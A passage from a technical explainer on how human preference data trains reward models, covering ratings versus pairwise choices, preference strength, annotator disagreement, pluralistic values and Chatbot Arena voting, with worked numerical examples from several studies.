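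Many of those choices probably were mistakes, and models trained on the reversed choices did better. But a reward model learns what most annotators prefer. If most of them believe an invented link is real, the choice made by someone who clicked on it will look like an error.

Changing the conditions in which people judge is more promising. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares three ways of collecting human choices for training a reward model. When annotators saw only the conversation and two responses, their choices improved the reward model's test score by 0.4 points. When they also had notes on the type of task and what a good response needed, the gain was 1.1 points. When they could also use search engines and leading language models, it was 3.2 points. Annotators can easily catch an invented link with a search engine. Using language models is more problematic, because annotators may adopt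 the models' opinions. Contractors on OpenAI's projects have also lost their jobs for using them.

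## Scores or comparisons: the HelpSteer2-Preference experiment

Most of the projects described so far asked people to choose between responses. The team behind the 2019 summaries had first tried ratings, but gave them up because annotators used the scale differently from one another and their ratings drifted over time. That experience doesn't settle whether ratings or comparisons train a better reward model. Testing this requires both for the same responses, which the chip company NVIDIA collected in a dataset called HelpSteer2-Preference.

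Ratings and comparisons each lose information. Suppose annotators rate explanations of inflation from 0 to 4, where 3 means mostly helpful. One explanation has a vivid example but never mentions wages, and another is complete but stiff. Both could get a 3 even if nearly everyone who saw them together would pick the same one. A choice alone doesn't record how much better the preferred response is. "A is better" could mean that B confuses inflation with unemployment or that B has a misplaced comma, and a reward model trained only on the choice treats both cases alike.

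### When ratings and choices conflict

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) had earlier tested whether the two formats favor the same responses. Some people rated single responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, on a scale from 1 to 7. Others saw two of its responses and either chose one or called them equal. The researchers converted the ratings into choices, so that a response rated 5 beat one rated 4, and compared them with the choices people had made directly. They repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo as the annotator.

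| Result for the same pair | Human annotators | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Bansal and colleagues report that ratings and choices disagree in about 60% of comparisons, but most of these disagreements involve a tie in one format. When both formats produced a winner, the human ratings and choices still favored opposite responses about a third of the time.

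The format may not be the main reason the ratings and choices disagree, because different people gave them. The researchers also measured agreement between people who all made choices, giving half a point when only one side said "equal". By this measure, one annotator agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time. Scoring the human column of the table the same way gives 63.1%. The comparison is rough, but a rating and a choice from different people seem to match about as well as two choices from different people.

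The annotators' explanations suggest that the format had some effect. In one case, people choosing between two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, but people rating the responses one at a time marked the denser one down heavily and thought it had not followed the instructions.

The format also affected the evaluation of finished models. The researchers had too few human judgments for training, so they trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices. Each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca-7B responses to each of 553 new instructions, and people judged the picks against responses from a stronger OpenAI model. When people judged by choosing, a random Alpaca-7B response won 33.9% of the time. Picking with the reward model trained on ratings raised this by 5.3 percentage points, and picking with the one trained on choices raised it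 by 11.2. When people judged by rating, the gains were 5.0 points for the model trained on ratings and 4.3 for the one trained on choices.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that an evaluation favors whichever model learned from the same format. A difference of 0.7 points on 553 instructions is too small to show that ratings were the better training data when the evaluation also used ratings. But the six-point advantage of choices did disappear in that evaluation, so a researcher would have reported a clear winner only after evaluating by choice.

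### Two kinds of answer from the same people

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had the same people score and compare responses, to remove the difference between annotators. Scale AI gave each pair of responses to three to five annotators. Each annotator rated both responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then said which was "slightly better", "better" or "much better" and wrote a justification. Annotators could not choose a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look closely at small differences. They could reject both responses only if both were very bad. In one such pair, the responses gave the time in Singapore as 8 p.m. and 10 p.m., when the right answer was early the next morning.

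The guidelines defined the three strengths:

- "Slightly better" was for minor differences or matters of taste between two responses that were equally correct and followed the instructions equally well. One example set a well-formatted account of photosynthesis with some extra facts against a plainer one.
- "Better" was for a clear winner over a response that was still acceptable.
- "Much better" was for cases such as a correct answer against a wrong one. In the example, a user wanted list items marked with lowercase letters, and the losing response used capitals and also claimed that exercise increases oxygen emissions.

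Annotators who saw no difference between two responses were supposed to prefer the shorter one, so some "slightly better" verdicts may reflect this rule rather than a preference.

The researchers then filtered the verdicts, which they had coded from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). For each pair they kept the three most similar verdicts and rounded their average to a whole number. They dropped the 10% of pairs whose three remaining verdicts spanned more than two points. A pair with verdicts of −3, −1, 2 and 3, for instance, would be dropped because the three most similar, −1, 2 and 3, span four points. They also excluded the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero. An average could round to zero even when a majority preferred one response, for example if two annotators found the first slightly better and one found the second slightly better. The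 final dataset had 7,118 pairs.

Removing disagreements raised agreement from 0.49 to 0.88 on a version of kappa that penalizes large differences more heavily. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of reliable data, but agreement would have risen even if the data were unreliable.

The ratings and choices matched far better than in the 2023 study. The difference between two responses' helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength of preference, and in 93% of the strong preferences the ratings differed by 3 or 4 points. This is unsurprising, since each annotator gave the ratings and the choice one right after the other and probably tried to be consistent. But the choices still added information, because when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators preferred one of them overall 45.5% of the time.

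The justifications averaged about four sentences. A language model classified 78% of them as discussing helpfulness, 61% correctness and 24% length, but only 6% style, such as friendliness or humor. These are the reasons annotators gave, and people don't always notice what influences them. Some annotators wrote that the two responses were equally good, although the form had required them to pick one.

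### What each kind of data was worth

Wang and colleagues trained all their reward models from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Models trained on ratings learned to predict the rating itself by reducing the squared error. A prediction of 2.5 for an explanation that annotators rated 3 has a squared error of 0.25. Models trained on choices used the Bradley–Terry formula. The researchers tested all the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A model succeeds on a prompt if it gives the better response the higher score.

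| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Choices without their strength | 91.5 |
| Choices, with strength as a margin | 91.5 |
| Choices, with strength as a weight | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then choices with strength as a weight | 93.7 |

The best model trained on ratings and the best trained on choices scored almost the same, provided that the choice data recorded how strong each preference was. Training on ratings first and then on choices added another 0.7 points. The researchers then moved the model's parameters further in the direction the second stage had changed them, which raised the score to 94.1, the highest of more than 140 reward models at the time.

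All these differences are small. The researchers also used RewardBench to select which saved version of each model to report, so the scores are probably a little high. After submitting the paper, they learned that 42 of their prompts shared a run of at least seven words with prompts in RewardBench. Without those prompts, the combined model scored 93.3 instead of 93.7. Removing 0.4% of the prompts changed the score by more than the gap between ratings and choices, so that gap means very little, and the gain from combining the two is uncertain.

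Two further experiments make it more likely that the choices contained information the ratings lacked. When the researchers repeated the second stage with choices derived from the ratings, the score stayed at 92.9. They also used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on comparisons, without a reward model. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a version of GPT-4 judges the responses, the model trained on real choices scored 40.4, compared with 32.6 for the model trained on choices derived from the ratings and 38.1 for the starting model. On Arena Hard, a harder test, the model trained on real choices again did better, by 52.8 to 47.7, but both models scored below the starting model's 55.7.

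Filtering also seems to have helped. The combined model scored 92.3 when the researchers kept the pairs with wide disagreement and used every verdict. The justifications did not help. Models that learned to write out a comparison before naming the better response scored 88.1 at best, while a similar model that learned only to name the better response scored 90.0. The researchers caution that about 6,600 loosely written justifications may be too few to judge the idea.

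RewardBench has since become much less useful. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that the best reward models already scored above 95% on it. They also note that GPT-4 had decided which response was better for some of the prompts, which favors reward models trained on GPT-4's judgments.

### Putting the size of the gap back

The table has two ways of using the strength of a choice. The margin works as it did for Llama 2, by subtracting a number from the score difference. NVIDIA's researchers instead multiplied the loss by the strength, so that a "much better" pair counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one. Their worked figures for a pair with a "much better" verdict show how the two methods differ:

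| Reward model's score for the preferred response | Plain loss | With a margin of 3 | With a weight of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points higher | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 point higher | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| 1 point lower | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 |
| 3 points lower | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

The margin heavily penalizes a reward model that ranks two responses correctly but scores them too close together. That makes sense only if "much better" corresponds to a score gap of about three points, which nobody has established. The weight doesn't need that assumption, and it concentrates the penalty on serious mistakes. Wang and colleagues suggest that the weight also limits the damage from annotators' errors, which are more common among slight preferences.

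Weighting changes what the scores mean. Suppose 70% of annotators call explanation A much better than B, and the other 30% call B slightly better. Under the plain Bradley–Terry formula, A's score is 0.85 higher than B's, which predicts that 70% of people will choose A. With a weight of 3 for "much better" and 1 for "slightly better", A's score is 1.95 higher, which corresponds to 87.5%. The weighted score combines how many people prefer A with how strongly they say they do, so it no longer predicts how often people will choose A.

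People also differ in how they use words such as "better", just as they do with numbers. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues collected more than 40,000 graded comparisons from over 6,400 annotators working for two companies. One company's verdicts clustered around "better" in either direction. The other company handled prompts in languages other than English, and its averaged verdicts clustered around no preference. The companies may have trained their annotators differently, or the second set of prompts may have been easier, which would make the responses closer in quality. If training explains the difference, a weight of 2 means different things in the two sets of data.

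The labels do carry information, however. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) set aside one annotator's verdict on each HelpSteer3 pair and checked how often it matched the others when they all favored the same response. When the others had mostly said "slightly better", the remaining annotator agreed with them 96.35% of the time. When their average preference was stronger, the remaining annotator agreed in all 3,929 verdicts. NVIDIA had already removed outlying verdicts, so agreement in the raw data would be much lower, but annotators agreed more often when the preference was stronger.

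Khorasani and colleagues also adjust for prompts where judgments are noisier. They subtract the margin from the score difference, then divide the result by an estimate of the prompt's noise, so that errors on noisier prompts are penalized less. Their best version also corrects for length. In comparisons judged by a reward model rather than people, it beat ordinary DPO 68% of the time on one set of prompts and 65% on the other.

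Other researchers try to recover the gap without asking annotators how strong their preference is. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) takes two choices and asks which shows the stronger preference. GPT-4.1 answered that question, so the strengths are a language model's estimates of how strongly people felt.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) builds on the observation that people often decide faster when their preference is strong. But some people generally decide faster than others. Suppose one annotator takes 5 seconds to reject an explanation that confuses inflation with unemployment and 40 seconds to choose between two sound ones, while a slower annotator takes 50 and 120 seconds on the same pairs. If a developer pooled the times, the slower annotator's easy choice would look like a weaker preference than the first annotator's hard one. ResponseRank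 therefore compares times only within a group where they mean roughly the same thing, such as one annotator's choices, and uses only their order.

The method then treats the choices themselves as items to rank, from strongest to weakest, with an imaginary choice of strength zero at the bottom. It calculates the probability of a ranking by repeatedly applying the formula for picking the best of several options, removing each pick from the list. Suppose the reward model gives the first annotator's easy pair a score gap of 2.0 and the hard pair a gap of 0.5. The probability of the observed order is then 0.74 × 0.62, or about 46%. If the gaps are swapped, it is about 14%, so training favors the larger gap for the faster choice. The plain Bradley–Terry formula gives 55% in both cases, so it favors neither. When a group contains only one choice, the two methods are identical.

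In simulations, ResponseRank matched the plain formula with 61% to 83% of the data. On real judgments of language models' responses, annotators' response times did not work. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the annotators' other tasks, such as writing justifications, obscured the time they spent deciding. Using annotators' own statements of how strongly they preferred a response improved the score on a newer version of RewardBench by 0.6 points, a gain that could easily be due to chance. Using agreement among four annotators worked best, improving the score by 3.0 points.

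Agreement is expensive to measure because it requires paying for four judgments of each pair, and Stiennon and colleagues had usually preferred to spend such money on more pairs. Like a score difference, agreement measures how reliably people choose one response over the other, not how strongly they prefer it.

### The same person, three days later

Using the strength of a choice assumes that the annotator would give much the same answer on another day. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes two ways to check one person's consistency. Researchers can show the same pair again later or look for circles, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Looking for circles takes less work because nobody judges anything twice. But a circle may only mean that the annotator switched criteria, for example from grammar to fluency.

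*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study from October, includes a small repeat test. Its participants judged responses to questions they had once asked ChatGPT themselves, so they didn't have to guess what a stranger wanted. One response in each pair drew on stored memories of the participant and the other did not. The options were "much better" or "slightly better" for either response, or "about the same". Ten participants came back after three days and judged some of the same pairs without seeing their earlier answers:

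| First verdict | Preferred the same response again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Both together | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

People changed their answers in almost a third of cases. Near-identical responses don't explain this, because the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences. Some people may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other response. Their needs may also have changed over the three days.

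In contrast, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that annotators who judged how similar two responses were gave very stable answers when they saw the same pairs again after a long delay and in the opposite order. Similarity may be easier to judge consistently than which response is better.

Because the figure for "slightly better" was low, the researchers in the memory study dropped those choices when they trained and tested their reward model. That left 291 of 673 preferences. The model's accuracy of 72.8% therefore applies only to preferences that people had called strong.

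Ten people and 29 repeated "slightly better" choices are weak evidence for discarding more than half of the preferences. The true rate could plausibly be from about 41% to 75% for "slightly better" and from about 60% to 84% for "much better". Even these ranges are too narrow, because judgments from the same person are not independent. The test alone can't show that the two kinds of choice differ. The direction of the difference is believable mainly because it fits the HelpSteer3 verdicts and Llama 2's reward models, which also predicted clear preferences better than slight ones.

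Inconsistent choices can still be useful. If people have a steady preference but depart from it at random, a repeat rate of 58.6% means that each "slightly better" choice matches that preference about 71% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found that dropping their annotators' less certain choices did not improve the reward model. Giving slight preferences less weight, as NVIDIA's researchers did, keeps the information they contain. It also avoids a shortage of data as models improve and strong preferences become rarer, as happened at Meta.

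## Questions with many good answers: the Infinity-Chat study

People often change their minds about the same two responses within days, and even consistent people disagree with one another. Most datasets can't show how much people disagree, because only a few people judge each response. If the public is evenly split over two responses, three annotators will still all pick the same one a quarter of the time (2 × (1/2)³). With 25 annotators, the chance is about 1 in 17 million.

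In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human judgments of every response or pair of responses in their study. They had GPT-4o sort real requests from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. It labeled 26,070 as open-ended and 8,817 as having a single valid answer. The open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time" and "Name one meaning of life," became a dataset called Infinity-Chat. They made up three quarters of the total, close to the 76% that Malaviya and colleagues found by a similar method.

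### Twenty-five judgments of everything

The researchers first needed responses that differed from one another, but language models often give similar ones. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth. The researchers therefore sorted each prompt's responses into 15 clusters and took one from each.

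They did this for 50 prompts, which gave 750 responses, and 25 people rated each one from 1 to 5. They also made ten pairs of responses per prompt. For each pair, 25 people said whether one response was much better, one was slightly better, or the two were similar. The 2,296 annotators supplied 31,250 judgments, or about 14 each. All spoke English as their first language, and most lived in or came from the United States, Britain or Canada.

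To measure disagreement over a rating, the researchers used Shannon entropy:

entropy = −(sum over the five ratings of p × log₂ p)

Here p is the share of annotators who gave a particular rating. The entropy is 0 if all annotators give the same rating, 1 if they divide evenly between two ratings, and 2.32 if they spread evenly over all five. Entropy doesn't depend on how far apart the ratings are. If half the annotators rate a response 4 and half rate it 5, the entropy is the same as if half rate it 1 and half rate it 5, even though the annotators barely disagree in the first case.

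For pairs, the researchers used another measure:

disagreement = 1 − (annotators in the larger camp + half of those who said "similar") / all annotators

If 10 people prefer the first response, 8 prefer the second and 7 call them similar, the disagreement score is 1 − 13.5/25, or 0.46. An even split between the two responses gives 0.5, the highest possible score. All 25 people answering "similar" also gives 0.5, so the pairs with the highest disagreement scores can include some on which everyone agreed.

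### How closely model scores followed people's

The researchers tested six reward models ranked near the top of RewardBench. They also tested two judges, GPT-4o and Prometheus, a model built for grading, each with two sets of instructions. They compared the models' scores with the average human rating using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when both put the responses in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

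| Responses compared | Reward models | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| All 750 | 0.330 | 0.305 |
| The 60% closest in human rating, chosen within each prompt | 0.312 | 0.248 |
| The 60% closest in human rating, chosen across all prompts | 0.178 | 0.138 |
| The 60 with the highest entropy | 0.175 | 0.276 |
| The 60 with the fewest people behind the most common rating | 0.322 | 0.281 |

Scores from both kinds of model matched the human ratings only loosely, even on the full set. The reward models did slightly worse than a much cruder measure, the probability that ordinary language models assigned to each response. That probability had an average correlation of 0.361 with the human ratings.

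Jiang and colleagues conclude that models agree less with people's judgments when responses are about equally good or when people disagree about them. The table supports this, but the size of the drop depends heavily on how one selects the responses. For reward models, the drop ranges from almost nothing to nearly half.

Some of the drop is also arithmetic, because correlations shrink when the things being compared differ less. If the average human ratings in a subset are half as spread out as in the full set, and the reward model's errors stay the same size, a correlation of 0.33 falls to about 0.17. That is roughly what happened when the researchers picked the closest responses across all prompts. When they picked them within each prompt, the differences between prompts remained and the correlation hardly changed. The same problem affects the responses with the highest entropy, because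 ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5 always average 3. With only 60 responses in a subset, chance alone can also shift a correlation by 0.2.

In the pair comparisons, the models' agreement with people apparently came mostly from pairs with a clear favorite. Across all 500 pairs, GPT-4o's scores for overall quality had a correlation of 0.239 with people's preferences. Without the 20% of pairs on which people disagreed least, the correlation was 0.054, so the scores apparently did little to predict which of two closer responses people would prefer.

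This matters for training even if the reward model is no worse at judging close pairs than expected. It still gives two equally popular metaphors different scores, and reinforcement learning on even a small difference can make one far more common. This may help explain why so many models compare time to a river, but Jiang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they also mention shared training data as a possible cause.

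### Many disagreements are about whether to call a tie

Two studies from 2026 suggest that people often disagree less than the figures imply. For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) hired professional script writers to write everyday conversations, such as a chef guiding a beginner through a recipe. At each turn, a language model wrote an alternative to the next line. Five annotators judged how closely the alternative matched the script in content and style, and whether it was reasonable to say. The resulting dataset, UPHELD, has 153,578 sets of these judgments.

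Agreement was modest, with a mean kappa of 0.33, and all five annotators agreed on only about a quarter of the items. Unanimity is hard to reach, though, because if each annotator independently gives the most common answer 76% of the time, all five will give it on about 25% of items.

Having many good answers probably explains only part of this disagreement. The annotators were comparing each line with a script, not saying which they liked better, and the conversations had fairly narrow goals. When GPT-4o wrote two continuations of the same UPHELD conversation, it judged their content to be similar 93% of the time, compared with 74% for open-ended questions. Much of the disagreement may come from how people use the scale, since one person might give "some overlap" a 3 and another a 4. In a pilot, annotators also struggled to say which of two reasonable lines was more reasonable, so the researchers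 switched to a yes-or-no question.

As with Infinity-Chat, a model judge did better where people agreed. When the judge used a five-point scale, its agreement with the annotators' most common answer was 0.63 if all five annotators gave that answer, 0.38 if three or four did, and 0.34 if only two did. The unanimous items were probably easier, since people agreed most about the lines the researchers had added as checks, which were either random or simply reworded from the script.

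In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026), a study of six model judges, five people compared the same 120 pairs of answers and could call a tie. In 63% of disagreements between two annotators, one called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68.

Two people can see the same small difference between two answers and give different verdicts because only one of them thinks it is worth mentioning. If they have to choose a winner, as they did on NVIDIA's form, the person who would have called a tie may pick at random. The two then record opposite preferences about half the time, although neither has misjudged anything and their tastes may be the same.

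Disagreement among the five annotators also limits how well any model judge can do on this test. After correction for chance, each annotator's agreement with the other four was between 0.30 and 0.41. The best model judge's agreement with all five was 0.32, about the same as that of some annotators with the other four.

### Error or a real difference?

Suppose 13 of 25 people prefer a short explanation of inflation and 12 prefer a long one. The two explanations may be so close that everyone is more or less guessing, and asking more people will average out the error. Or perhaps about half the people want brevity and the rest want detail, so following the majority overrules 12 people who have a real preference.

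The 13–12 split looks the same whether people have consistent tastes or are guessing, so distinguishing the two requires looking at the same people's other choices. Suppose half of them like brevity and pick the shorter response to any prompt 90% of the time, while the other half like detail and pick the longer one just as often. If the same person judges two prompts, they will pick the shorter response both times or the longer one both times in 82% of cases (0.9² + 0.1²). If everyone is guessing, the figure is 50%. But two different people will agree on a given pair of responses 50% of the time in either case, so the agreement rate that most papers report doesn't distinguish consistent tastes from guessing.

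Earlier projects give mixed evidence on whether disagreements are mistakes. The researchers in the 2020 summary project settled most of their disagreements through discussion, so many were probably oversights. But Zhang and colleagues argue in *Diverging Preferences* that developers are wrong to treat disagreements over unclear requests and matters of style as simple noise.

Close comparisons do seem to produce some noise. Casu and colleagues gave their model judges the same pairs twice, with the usual randomness in the models' output. In one of the tests, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 116 of 438 pairs. Verdicts changed most on open-ended prompts with two answers of similar quality. Differences in taste between people, such as a preference for brevity or detail, can't explain why a single model changes its verdict, so these changes look like error.

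Researchers also have to decide what to do with unusual annotators. Casu and colleagues started with six people and left one out for agreeing less with the others (0.49, compared with 0.56 among the other five). That is sensible if the person was careless, but if they had different tastes, it made the remaining data look more consistent by removing real preferences.

### Linking preferences to people

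Researchers need to know something about people to find out whether their disagreements follow from who they are. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants described their backgrounds and values, then talked to language models about subjects they chose, including ones they considered controversial. They rated up to four responses to each opening message on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

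Before the conversations, participants rated how important various qualities were to them. Most agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness mattered, with average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed widely about whether a model should share their values, and the average rating for that was 54.

Fourteen participants, seven of them religious and seven not, asked some version of "Does God exist?", and their preferences among responses still differed. The disagreement therefore can't be explained just by people asking about different things.

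Which model came out best depended on who was asked. A small model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and a small Llama model ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. These shifts are partly due to chance, since the researchers found that rankings based on only 100 people were very noisy. The study showed more firmly that no model pleased a majority. In the sample chosen to represent the United States, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of receiving a participant's highest rating among the few responses shown.

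PRISM includes many kinds of people but little data from each, with a median of 19 comparisons per person. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, combined a new dataset with a larger survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday prompts, participants chose among three responses written to express different values and one ordinary response from a Llama model. If someone says "I'm struggling with a loss", for example, one response might offer comfort through faith and another might say that healing takes time.

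The researchers scored each person's choices on two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to individual self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country, but most people were near the middle of both scales, so they differed by degree more than they split into opposing groups. Some of the variation must be chance, because each person's score on a scale was based on only about seven prompts.

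When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their responses were secular and favored self-expression. Only 41% of the people surveyed had preferences within the range that the models covered. If a religious annotator is asked to compare four responses and all of them are secular, the annotator still has to choose one, and the reward model learns nothing about the response that the annotator wanted.

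Asking one model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", instead of sampling four separately, raised the share of sets with at least one traditional response from 15% to 60%. In a test where GPT-4o stood in for annotators with particular values, models fine-tuned on separately sampled responses learned almost nothing, while those fine-tuned on the more varied responses beat the original model about 70% to 90% of the time.

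The team then used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, so researchers can check whether a person's choices on one prompt predict their choices on another. This is much harder with Infinity-Chat, which has about 14 judgments per person.

### A tie that describes nobody

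Even when the data records people's differences, a reward model with one score per response can't represent them. Return to the people who want either a short or a long explanation of inflation, in equal numbers, and who choose accordingly 90% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula gives these results:

| | People who want brevity | People who want detail | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the short explanation | 90% | 10% | 50% |
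| Score of the short one minus the long one | 2.2 | −2.2 | 0 |

The pooled scores are equal, although nobody finds the two explanations equally good. Training a language model on these scores doesn't make it more likely to write either kind of explanation, and can't teach it that the choice matters to people.

Adding a medium-length explanation doesn't help. People who want brevity prefer it to the long one, and people who want detail prefer it to the short one, so it wins half of its comparisons against each. Ratings would do better. If everyone gives the medium explanation 4 out of 5, and gives the other two either 5 or 1 depending on taste, the other two average only 3. Comparisons don't reveal this compromise because they don't record how much people dislike the losing response.

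When the groups are slightly unequal, training can make the language model write what the majority prefers almost every time. If 55% of people want brevity, the short explanation wins 54% of comparisons and its score is 0.16 higher. Suppose the model starts by writing short and long explanations equally often. With the KL penalty from the 2020 summary project (β = 0.05), training it to the optimum would make it write the short one 96% of the time, so the 45% of people who want detail would get it only 4% of the time.

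### Majorities that go in a circle

Pooled choices can also contradict each other. Suppose three annotators rank three explanations of inflation, where A is the shortest, B has the best example and C has the most facts:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | A | B | C |
| Second annotator | B | C | A |
| Third annotator | C | A | B |

The first and third annotators prefer A to B. The first and second prefer B to C. The second and third prefer C to A. No set of scores can match all three of these two-to-one majorities, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

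The Bradley–Terry model fits these preferences best by giving all three responses the same score. It then predicts a 50% chance that either response in a pair is preferred, but in every pair one response is actually preferred 67% of the time. Adding more annotators with the same three opinions would not change this. Each annotator's own ranking is consistent, so the mismatch does not come from annotator error. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem for elections in 1785.

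A developer could drop the scores and train a model to predict the winner of each pair. That model could reproduce the circle, but it would not identify a best explanation, since each one loses to another by two to one. A company that releases a new version whenever most people prefer it to the last one could also go in a circle. It could start with a chatbot that writes like A, move to C, then to B, then back to A, and win a majority each time.

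It is hard to say how often such circles occur in practice. Finding one requires several people to judge the same three responses, and in most datasets only one person judges the responses to each prompt.

### Separate scores and predicted disagreement

One remedy is to give each person their own reward model, or to use a shared one that adjusts to the person. This works for both examples, because each annotator's preferences fit on a single scale even when the group's do not. The main drawback is the amount of data required. PRISM's participants earned £9 an hour for about 70 minutes, or roughly £10.50 each. Paying a million users at that rate would cost £10.5 million, and each would supply only about 19 comparisons. Community Alignment collected more from each annotator and paid $28 to $90 an hour.

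Personal scores can also fail to reflect what a person needs at a given moment. Someone who usually likes short answers may want a long one the night before an exam. Scores tied to a person's religion, politics or health reveal private information, and Kirk and colleagues note that privacy risks remain in PRISM even though they replaced names with codes. They also warn that people may prefer things that are bad for them. For example, some participants wanted models to seem more human, despite evidence that this can cause harm.

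A reward model for each group needs far less data per person, but someone has to choose the groups. The survey behind Community Alignment suggests that countries would be a poor choice because people within each country differ so much. Jiang and colleagues are wary of relying on demographic groups at all, since this can lead to stereotypes. They think models should adapt to individuals.

If everyone still gets the same model, the developer also needs a rule for combining the groups' scores, and the choice of rule can determine who is worse off. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting different sets of 100 people pick the model that everyone would use. In the United States, models picked only by white participants were slightly better for the population as a whole than those picked by a representative group, but worse for non-white participants. A rule that maximizes average satisfaction would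 therefore allow a result that a rule protecting the least satisfied group would rule out.

Another approach keeps one reward model for everybody but has it predict the distribution of judgments. For each response, it might estimate what share of people would give each rating from 1 to 5. A response that everyone rates 3 has the same average as one that half rate 1 and half rate 5, but the predicted distributions would be very different.

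Checking such predictions is expensive because each pair needs many judgments. If 25 people judge a pair and split about evenly, the true share who prefer one response could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. With five people, the range is about 6% to 94%. Infinity-Chat's 12,500 pairwise judgments covered only 500 pairs. The same money could have bought one judgment on each of 12,500 pairs. A model can still learn from single judgments by combining those on similar prompts, but researchers need some pairs with many judgments to check whether it has learned correctly.

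A predicted range also doesn't show which opinion a particular user holds, but it can show that the answer depends on the user. The language model could then ask a question or offer two versions. *Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang and colleagues, includes methods for detecting pairs of responses that people disagree about, and suggests limiting the influence of those pairs on training and evaluation. This would keep a narrow majority from deciding the style of every response, but the model would also learn less from comparisons that depend on length or tone, where people's preferences often differ.

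## Votes from the public: Chatbot Arena and the effect of style

Annotators mostly judge answers to questions that somebody else asked. On Chatbot Arena, a free public website, the person who wrote the prompt also picks the better response, so the voter knows who is asking and why. The site has collected enough votes for its operators to estimate how much a response gains from being longer or more heavily formatted.

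Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened Chatbot Arena in April 2023. It later became LMArena, and it took its present name, Arena, on January 28, 2026, according to Messenger Bot's *Chatbot Arena Explained* (2026).

### From a vote to a rank

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any prompt and receives responses from two anonymous models. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting that the left response is better, the right one is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes by January 2024.

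Arena gives each language model one score, whereas a reward model scores each response. Arena applies the Bradley–Terry formula to all the votes at once and publishes the scores on the scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of decisive votes, and a 10-point lead to winning 51.4%.

Each score has a margin of error, which gives a range around it. A model's rank is one more than the number of models whose ranges lie entirely above its own, so several models can share a rank.

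### What voters miss

Voters who know what they meant to ask may still not know whether the answer is true. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students rejudge 160 comparisons between OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models. The students checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each pair. They agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time, and with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time. The researchers attributed most of the difference to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

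Those rates are inflated because GPT-4-Turbo usually won, whoever was judging. Ignoring ties, if a voter and an expert each chose at random but picked GPT-4-Turbo as often as they actually did, they would still agree 67% to 75% of the time.

When voters miss errors, a strong model's lead also looks smaller. Voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B 81% of the time, while the two experts preferred it 87% and 89% of the time. On Arena's scale, the voters' figure corresponds to a lead of about 250 points, and the experts' figures to an average lead of about 350.

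Style can outweigh accuracy for paid judges too. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji collected machine-generated answers with deliberate flaws and found that judges rated answers with factual errors above those that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

### Separating style from the model

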